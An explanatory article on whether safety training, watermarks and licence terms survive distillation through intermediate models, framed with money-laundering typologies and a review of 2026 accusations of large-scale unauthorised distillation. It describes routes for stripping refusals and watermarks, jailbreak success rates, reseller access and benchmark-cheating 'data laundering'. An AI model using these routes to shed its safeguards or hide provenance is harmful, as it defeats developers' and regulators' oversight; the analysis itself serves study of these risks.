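# Whether safety training, watermarks and licence terms survive distillation through an intermediate model

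## What is distillation through an intermediate model?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to give a small, cheap model much of the ability of a large, expensive one. A student can later serve as the teacher for another model, which makes it an intermediate model between the original teacher and the final student. The final student's developers can then train it without ever querying the original teacher.

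Developers usually train a capable model to decline harmful requests and set terms on how customers may use its output. Some also watermark its text so that they can recognise it later. Distillation copies abilities fairly well, but whether it also copies these restrictions, over one step or several, depends on how the student model learns.

### Learning from outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. To distil from outputs alone, a developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, stores the replies, and adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) until the student gives those replies a high probability. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's reply $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training drives down this loss:

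$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the reply so far. The loss is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the teacher's reply, with the sign reversed. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training changes the student most where it gave the teacher's tokens a low probability.

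An older and richer form of distillation uses the teacher's full probabilities. If $q(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the teacher gave to each possible token $v$, the loss becomes:

$$L_{\text{full}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The student now learns from likely tokens the teacher didn't write as well as from those it did. This requires access to the teacher's internals and, in its simplest form, a vocabulary that both models share. Output-only distillation requires only the ability to query the teacher. But if the teacher samples each token at exactly the probabilities $q$, the output-only loss averages out to the full loss over many replies, so an outsider can make up for part of the missing access by collecting more text.

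Supervised fine-tuning trains a model that already has general language ability by minimising the output-only loss on example prompts and replies. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that uses fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

In the output-only formula, the teacher's weights, its safety training and its owner's wishes can affect the student only through the teacher's replies, $y$. Two very different teachers that wrote the same replies would therefore produce the same student, and the student can't learn a behaviour that never shows in the replies. A behaviour can show in ways a human reader wouldn't notice, such as a faint statistical bias in word choice. The student may also have some caution from its own earlier training.

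### Where a restriction sits

Refusal behaviour, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, is stored in the model's weights. Filters are part of the separate software that passes prompts to the model and returns its replies, while terms of use and licences are set out in documents. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its model DeepSeek-R1 to show all three in operation.

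In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. They used its scores as a reward in R1's final round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which trained some caution into R1's weights. DeepSeek's own chat service also has a filter that compares each query with a keyword list, passes flagged conversations to another model for review, and withdraws replies that fail.

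R1 alone gave unsafe replies to 25.2% of the company's 1,120 sensitive test questions, and R1 with the filter to 8.5%. With jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its refusals), the figures were 85.9% and 4.3%. Much of the service's caution therefore came from the filter, which people who download R1 don't get. A student model can't inherit the filter either, because the filter is a separate program. At most, the student could pick up traces of it if someone collected training replies through a filtered service and left the stock refusals in.

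Licences and terms of service are even less directly connected to a model's weights. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT License, which permits nearly any use, with the slogan "Distill & commercialize freely!" (DeepSeek, 2025). It also began to allow customers to distil from the outputs of its paid service. R1's weights would have been the same if DeepSeek had forbidden distillation in both cases.

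The same separation came up in a small dispute on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *Model license*, Nekuromento asked a group called MadeAgents why its model had a licence that allows commercial use when the Qwen model it was built on had a non-commercial research licence. MadeAgents agreed and corrected the licence.

### Direct and layered distillation

Direct distillation has one hop, from teacher A to student B. In layered distillation A teaches B, and B then teaches C. B is the intermediate model. Written as a chain, with $D_B$ for the replies of A that B's makers kept and $D_C$ for the replies of B that C's makers kept, the path is:

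$$A \to D_B \to B \to D_C \to C$$

Everything C gets from A has to pass through each item between them. If a behaviour is lost at one of these items, C cannot get it from A.

Researchers have run such a chain openly and lawfully. DeepSeek carried out the step from A to B itself. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on about 800,000 samples. One of these, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, became DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It has about a fiftieth of R1's 671 billion parameters. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, it solved 69.7% at the first attempt, against 79.8% for R1 and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.6%, while one of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning reached 47.0%.

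Most of those 800,000 samples, which B was trained on, came from a teacher that had not yet had part of its safety training. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with replies from a version of the model saved before the training round with the safety reward. Guo and colleagues kept only the correct replies. The other 200,000 or so samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and partly reused data from an earlier DeepSeek model. The students then got supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning.

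In *TextSeal*, a paper from Meta, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) used the 14-billion-parameter model to teach Qwen2.5-3B, which is the hop from B to C. Qwen describes this 3-billion-parameter model as pretrained only and advises against using such models for conversation. The teacher wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. In the control condition, which had no watermark, 2,400 solutions passed a filter for finished reasoning, a correct answer and no looping text. After training on them, the student's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 64.5% to 75.5%.

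Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, repeated this hop on a much larger scale, with 24 starting models and up to 50 students from each. Outside watermark research, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a chain through R1's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, chosen because it found correct answers more often than another candidate teacher did.

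These scores show learning at both hops. They do not measure how much of R1's ability reached the 3-billion-parameter model, because the tests differ and B's skill comes partly from the Qwen model it was built on. R1's base model may itself have learned indirectly from OpenAI models. Guo and colleagues disclose that the web pages used to train it contained many answers written by those models, though they say they did not include such text on purpose.

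### A toy case

Suppose A receives 10,000 questions, answers 9,800 and refuses the other 200, which ask for something harmful. B's makers want good examples, so they keep only replies that contain a complete answer. This filter unintentionally removes all 200 refusals. If every answer passes, B trains on 9,800 answers and no refusals. Any refusals B still produces come from its earlier training or from some indirect effect of the examples.

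Suppose B still has a weak habit of refusing from that earlier training. Given 10,000 new questions with the same mix, it declines 50 of the 200 harmful ones and answers the other 150. C's makers filter out the 50 refusals in the same way, so C trains on 9,950 answers. These include 150 answers to the kind of question that A declined, which B's training data did not contain. With these invented numbers, the step from B to C removes refusals again and also adds examples of answering harmful questions.

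Without the filter, B would have been trained on all 200 refusals. If B then refused 160 of the next 200 harmful questions, and C reproduced four in five of B's refusals, C would refuse 128 of the 200, or 64%, because the losses from the two steps compound.

In the real mathematics chain, the gap arises earlier, in the choice of prompts, because competition problems give a model nothing to refuse. Sander and colleagues discarded more than half of their control solutions, but they were filtering out errors and unfinished work, and probably few of the solutions, if any, were refusals. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* describes dropping only the 10 of 1,373 items for which the teacher never found a correct answer. This lighter filtering would preserve refusals no better, because a refusal is never a correct answer.

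### Authorised and adversarial distillation

The training procedure is the same whether or not the teacher's owner approves. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation mainly by permission. Authorised distillation happens inside a company or under an open model's permissive licence, and can use the teacher's internal probabilities and activations as well as its text. Adversarial distillation often involves covert or indirect access to outputs alone, and often breaks the developer's terms of use or licence.

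The word "often" leaves the boundary unclear. The Forum refers to malicious actors throughout the brief, yet a start-up that breaks a provider's terms to build a harmless tutoring model only partly fits that description. The Forum also concedes that each method it lists has benign uses, which makes detection hard. Its main worry, for which it gives no measurements, is that students keep strong coding ability while learning little or nothing of the teacher's safety training.

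A chain complicates the distinction because each hop has its own status. If B's makers used A's outputs in breach of A's terms and then released B under a permissive licence, C's makers could distil from B in good faith and with permission from B's makers. Licences can also change along a lawful chain. R1 carries the MIT License. NVIDIA offers its copy of the 14-billion-parameter model under its own licence and also lists MIT and Apache 2.0 (another permissive licence). Qwen2.5-3B carries Qwen's research licence. The strictest terms in this example seem to come from the weights that C started from, at the end of the chain, and not from R1.

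### How researchers measure survival

The usual measure of refusals is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. It suits prompts for which refusal is the only acceptable response, and it is not interchangeable with other safety scores. Guo and colleagues sorted replies to their sensitive questions into unsafe, safe and refused, and counted an informative answer with suitable warnings as safe. R1 without its filter refused only 5.6% of the questions and gave unsafe replies to 25.2%, so it answered about 69% safely. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would give an attack success rate of 94%.

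A test of where a model came from is judged by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of distilled models that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other models that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a test that flags every model has a perfect true-positive rate. The proportion of flagged models that were actually distilled also depends on how common distillation is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are distilled, and a test flags 80% of the distilled models and 1% of the rest. It would flag 8 distilled models and about 10 that were not distilled. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about one.

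A watermark test's false-positive rate can also vary with the secret key, so an accused developer would want to know the rate for the accuser's key as well as the stated rate. Chang and colleagues checked their test on models that had never learned from the watermarked teacher, with the threshold set to wrongly accuse 5% of them. The actual rate was 4.3% for the median key but about 25% for the worst of 1,000 keys. Chance alone would rarely have pushed the worst key's rate above 13.5%.

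With these measures, we can ask of any chain from A to C whether C still refuses what A refused, whether the holder of A's secret key can still detect A's watermark in C, and whether the terms that A's owner wrote bind the makers of C, who may never have seen them.

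## How can laundering typologies sort the routes around a restriction?

Any hop in a chain can separate a model's abilities from the restrictions on them, and this can happen in several ways. Money laundering investigators face a comparable problem, since they too deal with something valuable whose history is missing, and they sort their cases into typologies. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), a regional body that helps governments counter laundering, generally classes a series of arrangements as a typology when they work similarly or use the same methods.

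A typology describes how a method works, stage by stage, and the warning signs it leaves. In structuring, for example, launderers split a large sum into many small deposits, often through several people and accounts, so that no deposit reaches the amount a bank must report. APG also lists mingling, which combines criminal money with honest business income, and the use of shell companies and nominees to hide who controls the money. The warning signs in *Money-laundering* (2018), a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), include frequent large cash transactions and customers who know little about the business they claim to run. Such a sign gives a bank a reason to look closer but doesn't prove laundering, because many honest businesses take in a lot of cash.

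### Placement, layering and integration

The UNODC module divides laundering into three stages. In placement, criminal money enters the financial system. In layering, launderers move it through a series of transactions that break the trail back to the crime. In integration, the money returns to the criminal from what seems to be a legitimate source. A drug trafficker who buys a restaurant, for instance, can bank drug money along with the day's takings and later draw it out as profit. Launderers are most exposed during placement, because large amounts of cash attract suspicion.

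The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards on money laundering, describes much the same sequence in *Professional Money Laundering* (2018), its report on people who launder for a fee. Professional launderers collect a client's money, pass it through a chain of accounts, and return it or invest it for the client. They often hold several clients' funds in the same accounts, which makes any one client's share harder to trace.

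UNODC notes in its overview that real cases can skip, combine or repeat stages. For example, placement and layering can happen together when money mules, who move money for others, deposit drug cash in small amounts and then pay it to a shell company for supposed services.

### Laundering in writing on AI

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, applied the three stages to distillation to show how it could be used to cheat on benchmarks. For placement, they trained a small teacher on the test questions of GPQA, a set of difficult science problems. For layering, they distilled the teacher into a new student using a separate set of medical exam questions. Integration was the student's GPQA score, which averaged 73.9% although the student had never seen the test. The same small model scored 25.8%, about what guessing would give, when trained without the teacher. Inspecting the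 student's training questions would not have revealed the cheating. Mansurov and colleagues add that researchers could do this by accident if they didn't know what their teacher had been trained on.

*Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses "data laundering" differently, to mean training a model on rewritten versions of someone's text so that the owner can't show that the model learned from the originals. This requires no intermediate model.

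*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of laundering to legal rights. It defines "license laundering" as stripping or replacing the rights and obligations attached to an asset as it moves through an AI supply chain. This includes giving a definite licence to material that had no declared one, and replacing one type of licence with another. Both happen in the paper's example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a widely used language model labelled Apache 2.0. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three require derivatives to keep the same obligations.

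*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes a different fault, "permissive-washing", in which material is labelled as free to reuse but published without the licence text and notices that would make the label dependable. The label may still be the one the owner intended. The paper contrasts this with an earlier use of "license laundering" by Longpre and colleagues, for datasets that hosting platforms label more permissively than their creators intended.

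"Copyright laundering" is the closest match to layered distillation. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, define it as using several generations of models, each trained on synthetic data from the last, to erase the origin of protected expression. An author suing for copying must normally show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. After several generations, there may be no recognisable passage left to compare. This is a legal argument, and how much protected expression survives each generation is a separate, empirical question.

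The definitions differ on whether intent matters. Li and colleagues, like Mukherjee and Chang, describe attempts to hide where something came from. The licence studies compare labels and files, so they count a careless upload the same way as a deliberate deception.

### Five routes

The table below matches each route around the restriction to the stage of money laundering it most resembles. It combines writing on money laundering and on AI, and is not an established typology.

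| Route | Nearest stage | Restriction lost | Trace left | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through resellers | Placement | The provider's limits on who may use the model, and for what | Queries and replies under the reseller's account | The provider has the logs; the reseller knows the customer |
| Rewriting or mixing of outputs | Layering | A watermark, or wording that the owner could recognise | The meaning of the text, and perhaps a weakened statistical pattern | Whoever prepared the training data |
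| An intermediate model | Layering | Any refusals, watermark or terms that don't reach the next student | Any behaviour of the teacher that the intermediate model reproduces | The intermediate model's developers |
| Relabelling of licences | Integration | Conditions such as a ban on commercial use | A mismatch between upstream and downstream labels | The original publisher and the site that hosts the files |
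| Public datasets of model outputs whose origin is forgotten | Integration | Any terms that came with the outputs | Dataset descriptions, and errors that recur in later models | Many dataset compilers, each with a part of it |

A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, much as a nominee or money mule acts for someone else. The provider sees the reseller's account but not necessarily the customers behind it, and if many customers share the account, their queries mix as laundering clients' funds do. The Frontier Model Forum associates indirect access with adversarial distillation, but resale can also be an ordinary, authorised business, and a reseller may not know what a customer does with the replies. FATF likewise reports that some money mules do not know they are moving criminal money. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks the US government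 to assess the merits of sanctions on those "engaging in or facilitating" such attacks, and "facilitating" might cover some resellers.

Li and colleagues measured how much evidence an owner can lose when text is rewritten before training. They trained Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and applied five standard tests for whether a model has learned from a given text. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unused texts, the tests detected 85% to 100% of the articles used in training. When they trained the model on rewritten versions instead, the tests detected 0% to 10% of the originals, roughly the rate expected by chance.

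Li and colleagues then built a test that allows for rewriting. Another language model rewrites both the owner's texts and a comparison set that the accused model was never trained on. The test tries a range of broad styles, refines the most promising one, and checks whether the accused model responds differently to the two sets. This strengthened the standard tests on all three model families they tried. Because the search keeps whichever style separates the two sets best, a fair audit would also run it on models known not to have been trained on the owner's texts in any form. The experiment on Llama 2 used an encyclopedia rather than a teacher model's replies, so it is only an analogy for distillation.

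An intermediate model works more like a shell company. Rewriting ties each new text to an old one, but an intermediate model can answer new prompts, so its student's training data need not contain any sentences from the original teacher. The intermediate model's developers know what they trained it on. Mukherjee and Chang point out that a model's developers have the evidence of its origins, while an author who wants to sue them does not.

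Relabelling can happen by mistake, as it did with MadeAgents' model, because publishers on Hugging Face fill in the licence field themselves. Jewitt and colleagues traced chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence.

The best evidence on forgotten origins comes from *Model Maps* (2026), in which Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand from published reports. They recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps from the finished model. The steps include datasets, filters and benchmarks as well as models, so nine steps don't amount to nine hops of distillation. Records were missing even for OLMo 3, a model from the research institute AI2 that is supposed to be fully open. Hong and colleagues either couldn't find the documentation for six of the 681 items in its ancestry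 or found that it no longer existed.

OLMo 3's developers had avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because they considered the Llama licence too restrictive. But one of their training datasets, OpenThoughts3, included prompts from another dataset, Big-Math, and Llama 3.1 had rewritten those prompts. Hong and colleagues treat this as a potential licence violation. It is a weaker example of distillation, because the Llama text consisted of questions and supervised fine-tuning trains a model on the answers. OLMo 3 may therefore have learned very little from Llama in this way.

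In a similar case, Anthropic unintentionally collected outputs of Claude 3 from the web and trained an early version of Claude 4 on them. The new model then repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had made up. Nobody had broken Anthropic's terms, but the outputs were no longer labelled as Claude 3's, and the repeated falsehoods revealed their source.

### One imagined chain

Suppose company A sells access to a model and forbids customers from training competing models on its replies. A reseller buys access and supplies 30,000 replies to a start-up that A has never dealt with. In laundering terms, this is placement, the stage at which A has its best chance of noticing anything, because its logs record the queries.

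The start-up mixes the replies with 70,000 texts from elsewhere and trains model B on the mixture. It then has B write 50,000 new replies to new prompts. Mixing the texts and using an intermediate model are both forms of layering.

In the integration stage, the start-up publishes the 50,000 replies under a permissive licence, with no mention of A. A university group finds the dataset, reads its licence and uses it to train model C, which seems to come entirely from open data. If other people copy the dataset into larger collections and leave out its description, the start-up's name will disappear too.

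The reseller appears in A's logs, the start-up appears in the reseller's books, and the start-up knows what went into B, but the university group has only the label. Investigators could read every example that C learned from without finding one that A's model wrote. To connect C to A, they would have to combine records from several organisations, at least one of which would have a reason to refuse.

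### Where the analogy fails

When a launderer moves $1 million out of an account, that account has $1 million less in it. FATF found that the sums tend to match in the long run even when launderers swap criminal cash for legitimate payments in another country. An investigator can therefore look for totals that balance. This check doesn't work for distillation, because the teacher loses nothing when a student learns from it, and one set of replies can train any number of students. A court also can't seize the copied ability and hand it back, though it might stop someone from using the model.

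An advantage can also shrink as it passes along the chain. Mansurov and colleagues extended their benchmark experiment to five hops, with each student teaching the next. When the students learned only from their teachers, GPQA accuracy fell from 74.8% after the first hop to 72.2% after the fifth. When they also learned from the correct answers to the medical questions, it fell from 70.7% to 54.0%. The model scored 25.8% without a teacher. The last student kept about 95% of the first student's gain over that score in the teacher-only chain, and about 63% in the other.

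These were single runs with a tiny, old model on multiple-choice questions, and each student trained on its teacher's score for every option, which is more than an outsider usually gets. The percentages are therefore probably a poor guide to current chatbots. But the two chains had the same number of hops and very different losses, so counting hops isn't enough to predict what survives. A trace of the teacher could fade while the useful ability remains, or the reverse.

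Unlike money laundering, which begins with a crime, distillation is often permitted. The chain from R1 through a Qwen student to a third model resembles layering, but nothing illicit happens at the start. Breaking a provider's terms may be a breach of contract without being a crime. Hong and colleagues found that many developers train on another model's outputs without calling it distillation, so it is also unclear which developers count as distilling.

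The largest gap in the comparison with laundering concerns knowledge. The UN convention against organised crime, which the UNODC module quotes, requires countries to criminalise laundering when people do it intentionally, "knowing that such property is the proceeds of crime". OLMo 3's developers were trying to avoid Llama, and the imagined university group had never heard of A, so neither would meet that standard, though both would appear on a map of routes. The map would show the path that outputs took, but whether anyone did wrong depends on what the people at each step knew and had agreed to.

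Financial rules deal with unknowing recipients partly by expecting them to take reasonable care over where funds come from. Mukherjee and Chang propose a stricter rule for copyright, a presumption against any model derived mainly from an infringing one unless its developers can prove a clean lineage. It isn't obvious how much care would be enough. OLMo 3's developers checked for Llama among their direct sources, but it was two datasets further upstream.

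## What does the public record show about real campaigns?

During 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused a growing list of Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale without permission. Chinese officials called the accusations groundless. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has a stake in how people read the evidence. It also keeps records of the queries sent to Claude, which few others can examine.

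### Anthropic's figures

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the accounts broke its regional restrictions and its terms of service.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Grounds for naming the company |
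|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewording | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

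MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its own open student models on about 800,000 samples. But an exchange isn't equivalent to a training sample, because a coding agent can go through dozens of exchanges on one task and developers discard many replies.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. It compared internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

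These seem like good grounds for saying who sent the queries, but weaker grounds for saying what happened to the replies, because a provider's logs end when the reply goes out. Anthropic had to infer from the prompts and release dates that the replies were used for training, and in which models. It published totals and descriptions but no logs, so outsiders can't repeat the attribution.

Some of the alleged use also differs from ordinary distillation. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. A grade conveys some of Claude's judgement but none of its wording, so a watermark in Claude's text couldn't reach the student this way. Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive queries, and thinks the purpose was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid topics censored in China.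 In that case, Claude would have helped add a restriction to the student.

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In a letter of 10 June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of carrying out more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story published by Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company had disrupted since December 2025. By then Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs and attributing over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

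Adding these two Alibaba figures together would probably count some exchanges twice, because the larger one covers a period that began in May. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges for four companies. That equals the February total plus the June figure for Alibaba, so it evidently leaves out the September figure. SCSP warns that these are allegations by a provider and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

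### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's first set of figures. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said in the memo that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the memo suggests OpenAI's attempts to block distillation had not stopped it.

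Just Security, a law and policy site, treats the memo as corroboration of Anthropic's account. The memo partly corroborates it, because two companies with separate logs accused DeepSeek within a fortnight, which makes a simple misidentification by one of them less likely. But OpenAI's quoted statements are about employees and their accounts, and don't show which DeepSeek model, if any, was trained on the outputs.

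Google has made accusations too. In written testimony to the same House committee in April, Mahmood cited a report from Google's threat intelligence group as evidence that all the major US AI companies had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks.

### The US government's advisory

In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused China of industrial-scale distillation campaigns but argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

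The fullest official account followed on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The table below draws on the advisory and on SecureWorld's summary of it, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

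| Company | Alleged period | American models | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen listed, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen models' coding and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
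| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Step 4's coding and agent functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The dates for DeepSeek can't all be right. At least eight of the twelve models that the agencies list came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, including Claude 3.7 (February), Grok 4 (July) and GPT-5 (August). Another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September, which is late to count as mid-2025.

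"R1 and V3" may include the updated versions that DeepSeek released during 2025. That would explain how Claude 3.7 could have contributed to a model called R1, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the stated period. The agencies may have combined records from several periods. Either way, the list is not good evidence about the original R1, the model whose apparent efficiency caused alarm in Washington.

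Moonshot's list has smaller problems. "Nano Banana" is a popular name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so the agencies seem to have counted one model twice. They also listed GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A developer can distil from that model without having an OpenAI account or breaking the terms of OpenAI's paid service. This does not refute the central accusation, but it suggests that the agencies did not check the lists very carefully, and that the lists mix permitted distillation with the alleged abuse.

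The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic. SecureWorld reports that the advisory mentions MiniMax's 24-hour switch and refers to industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. Both details appeared in Anthropic's February post. The agencies may well have their own intelligence, but readers can't tell which claims rest on it. SecureWorld also points out that the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is an inference and that the advisory gives no direct evidence for it.

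### Access through resellers

Reselling is the best-documented route. Anthropic says one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and the routers OpenAI describes seem to have served a similar purpose.

Journalists have found a market for resold access to AI models without relying on any provider's logs. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network of illegal resellers and argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue them.

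The reseller market's existence doesn't show how much distillation goes through it. People in China who only want Claude's help with their work also need a reseller, and SCSP notes that the presence of such a service doesn't prove that every customer is distilling. Outsiders can confirm that resellers exist and advertise, but linking a particular reseller to a particular student model requires the provider's logs or the reseller's records.

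### Other people's conversations

Anthropic's September accusations cover users' conversations as well as labs' own queries to Claude. Some labs bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Others allegedly fed Claude users' conversations with the labs' own models, or passed customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. The Chinese business outlet Caixin also reported in *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and others of misusing user data.

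When a lab buys transcripts, the kind of evidence Anthropic relied on in February is weaker. Ordinary users wrote the prompts for ordinary purposes, so the queries needn't show the repetition or narrow focus of a planned campaign. The lab that trains on the replies may never have contacted Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls buying third-party conversations an "elusive vector", compared with direct attacks that may be simple enough to stop.

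The claim is also harder for outsiders to check. A sale between a reseller and a lab leaves no entry in Anthropic's logs, so Anthropic presumably learned of the purchases another way. Invoices or a copy of the dataset would settle whether the purchases happened, but neither is public. If the claim is true, the data was resold and its origins could then be forgotten, because a file of transcripts can change hands again without any record of the terms that Claude's users had accepted.

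### What researchers have published themselves

Chinese researchers have publicly described some of their use of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for a story that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

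The translation step is a documented case of rewriting, since the student learned partly from text that o1 had not worded. The researchers named both models, so they weren't hiding anything, but a reader who had only the translated examples would have less of o1's wording to recognise. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to their value, since developers evidently considered a few thousand well-chosen answers worth training on.

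Alibaba's researchers published a paper in April 2025 about using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the replies, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. This is better evidence than an accusation because it comes from the company itself, but it supports a narrower claim because it concerns OpenAI's models, not Claude or fraudulent accounts. Whether this use broke OpenAI's terms, which restrict using outputs for competing models but allow exceptions, is a separate question.

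An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Such documents show that the practice is widespread and that many researchers see no need to conceal it, but they can't establish how much it has contributed to the leading Chinese companies' main products.

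### Has anyone used an intermediate model to hide a source?

None of these accounts describes a developer that trained an intermediate model on American models' outputs in order to hide where a later model's abilities came from. The intermediaries in the accusations are resellers, routers and cloud platforms, which pass on queries and replies but don't learn from them. They can conceal who sent the queries, but the student still receives the teacher's replies unchanged.

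This absence is weak evidence that nobody does it. American providers find campaigns by watching their own traffic, and training a student on an intermediate model's outputs sends no traffic to them. A company could do that step on its own computers and never mention it. Most developers would also have little reason to use an intermediate model if they can get the teacher's replies directly and face few consequences for using them.

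Unconcealed chains may be common, however. If the agencies are right that R1 learned from American models, R1 is an intermediate model, and so are its Qwen students. Developers who distilled from those students, as the watermark researchers at Meta did, would be two or more hops from GPT without having tried to hide anything. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry says that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Some abilities of American models could therefore have passed through Chinese models and back to American companies.

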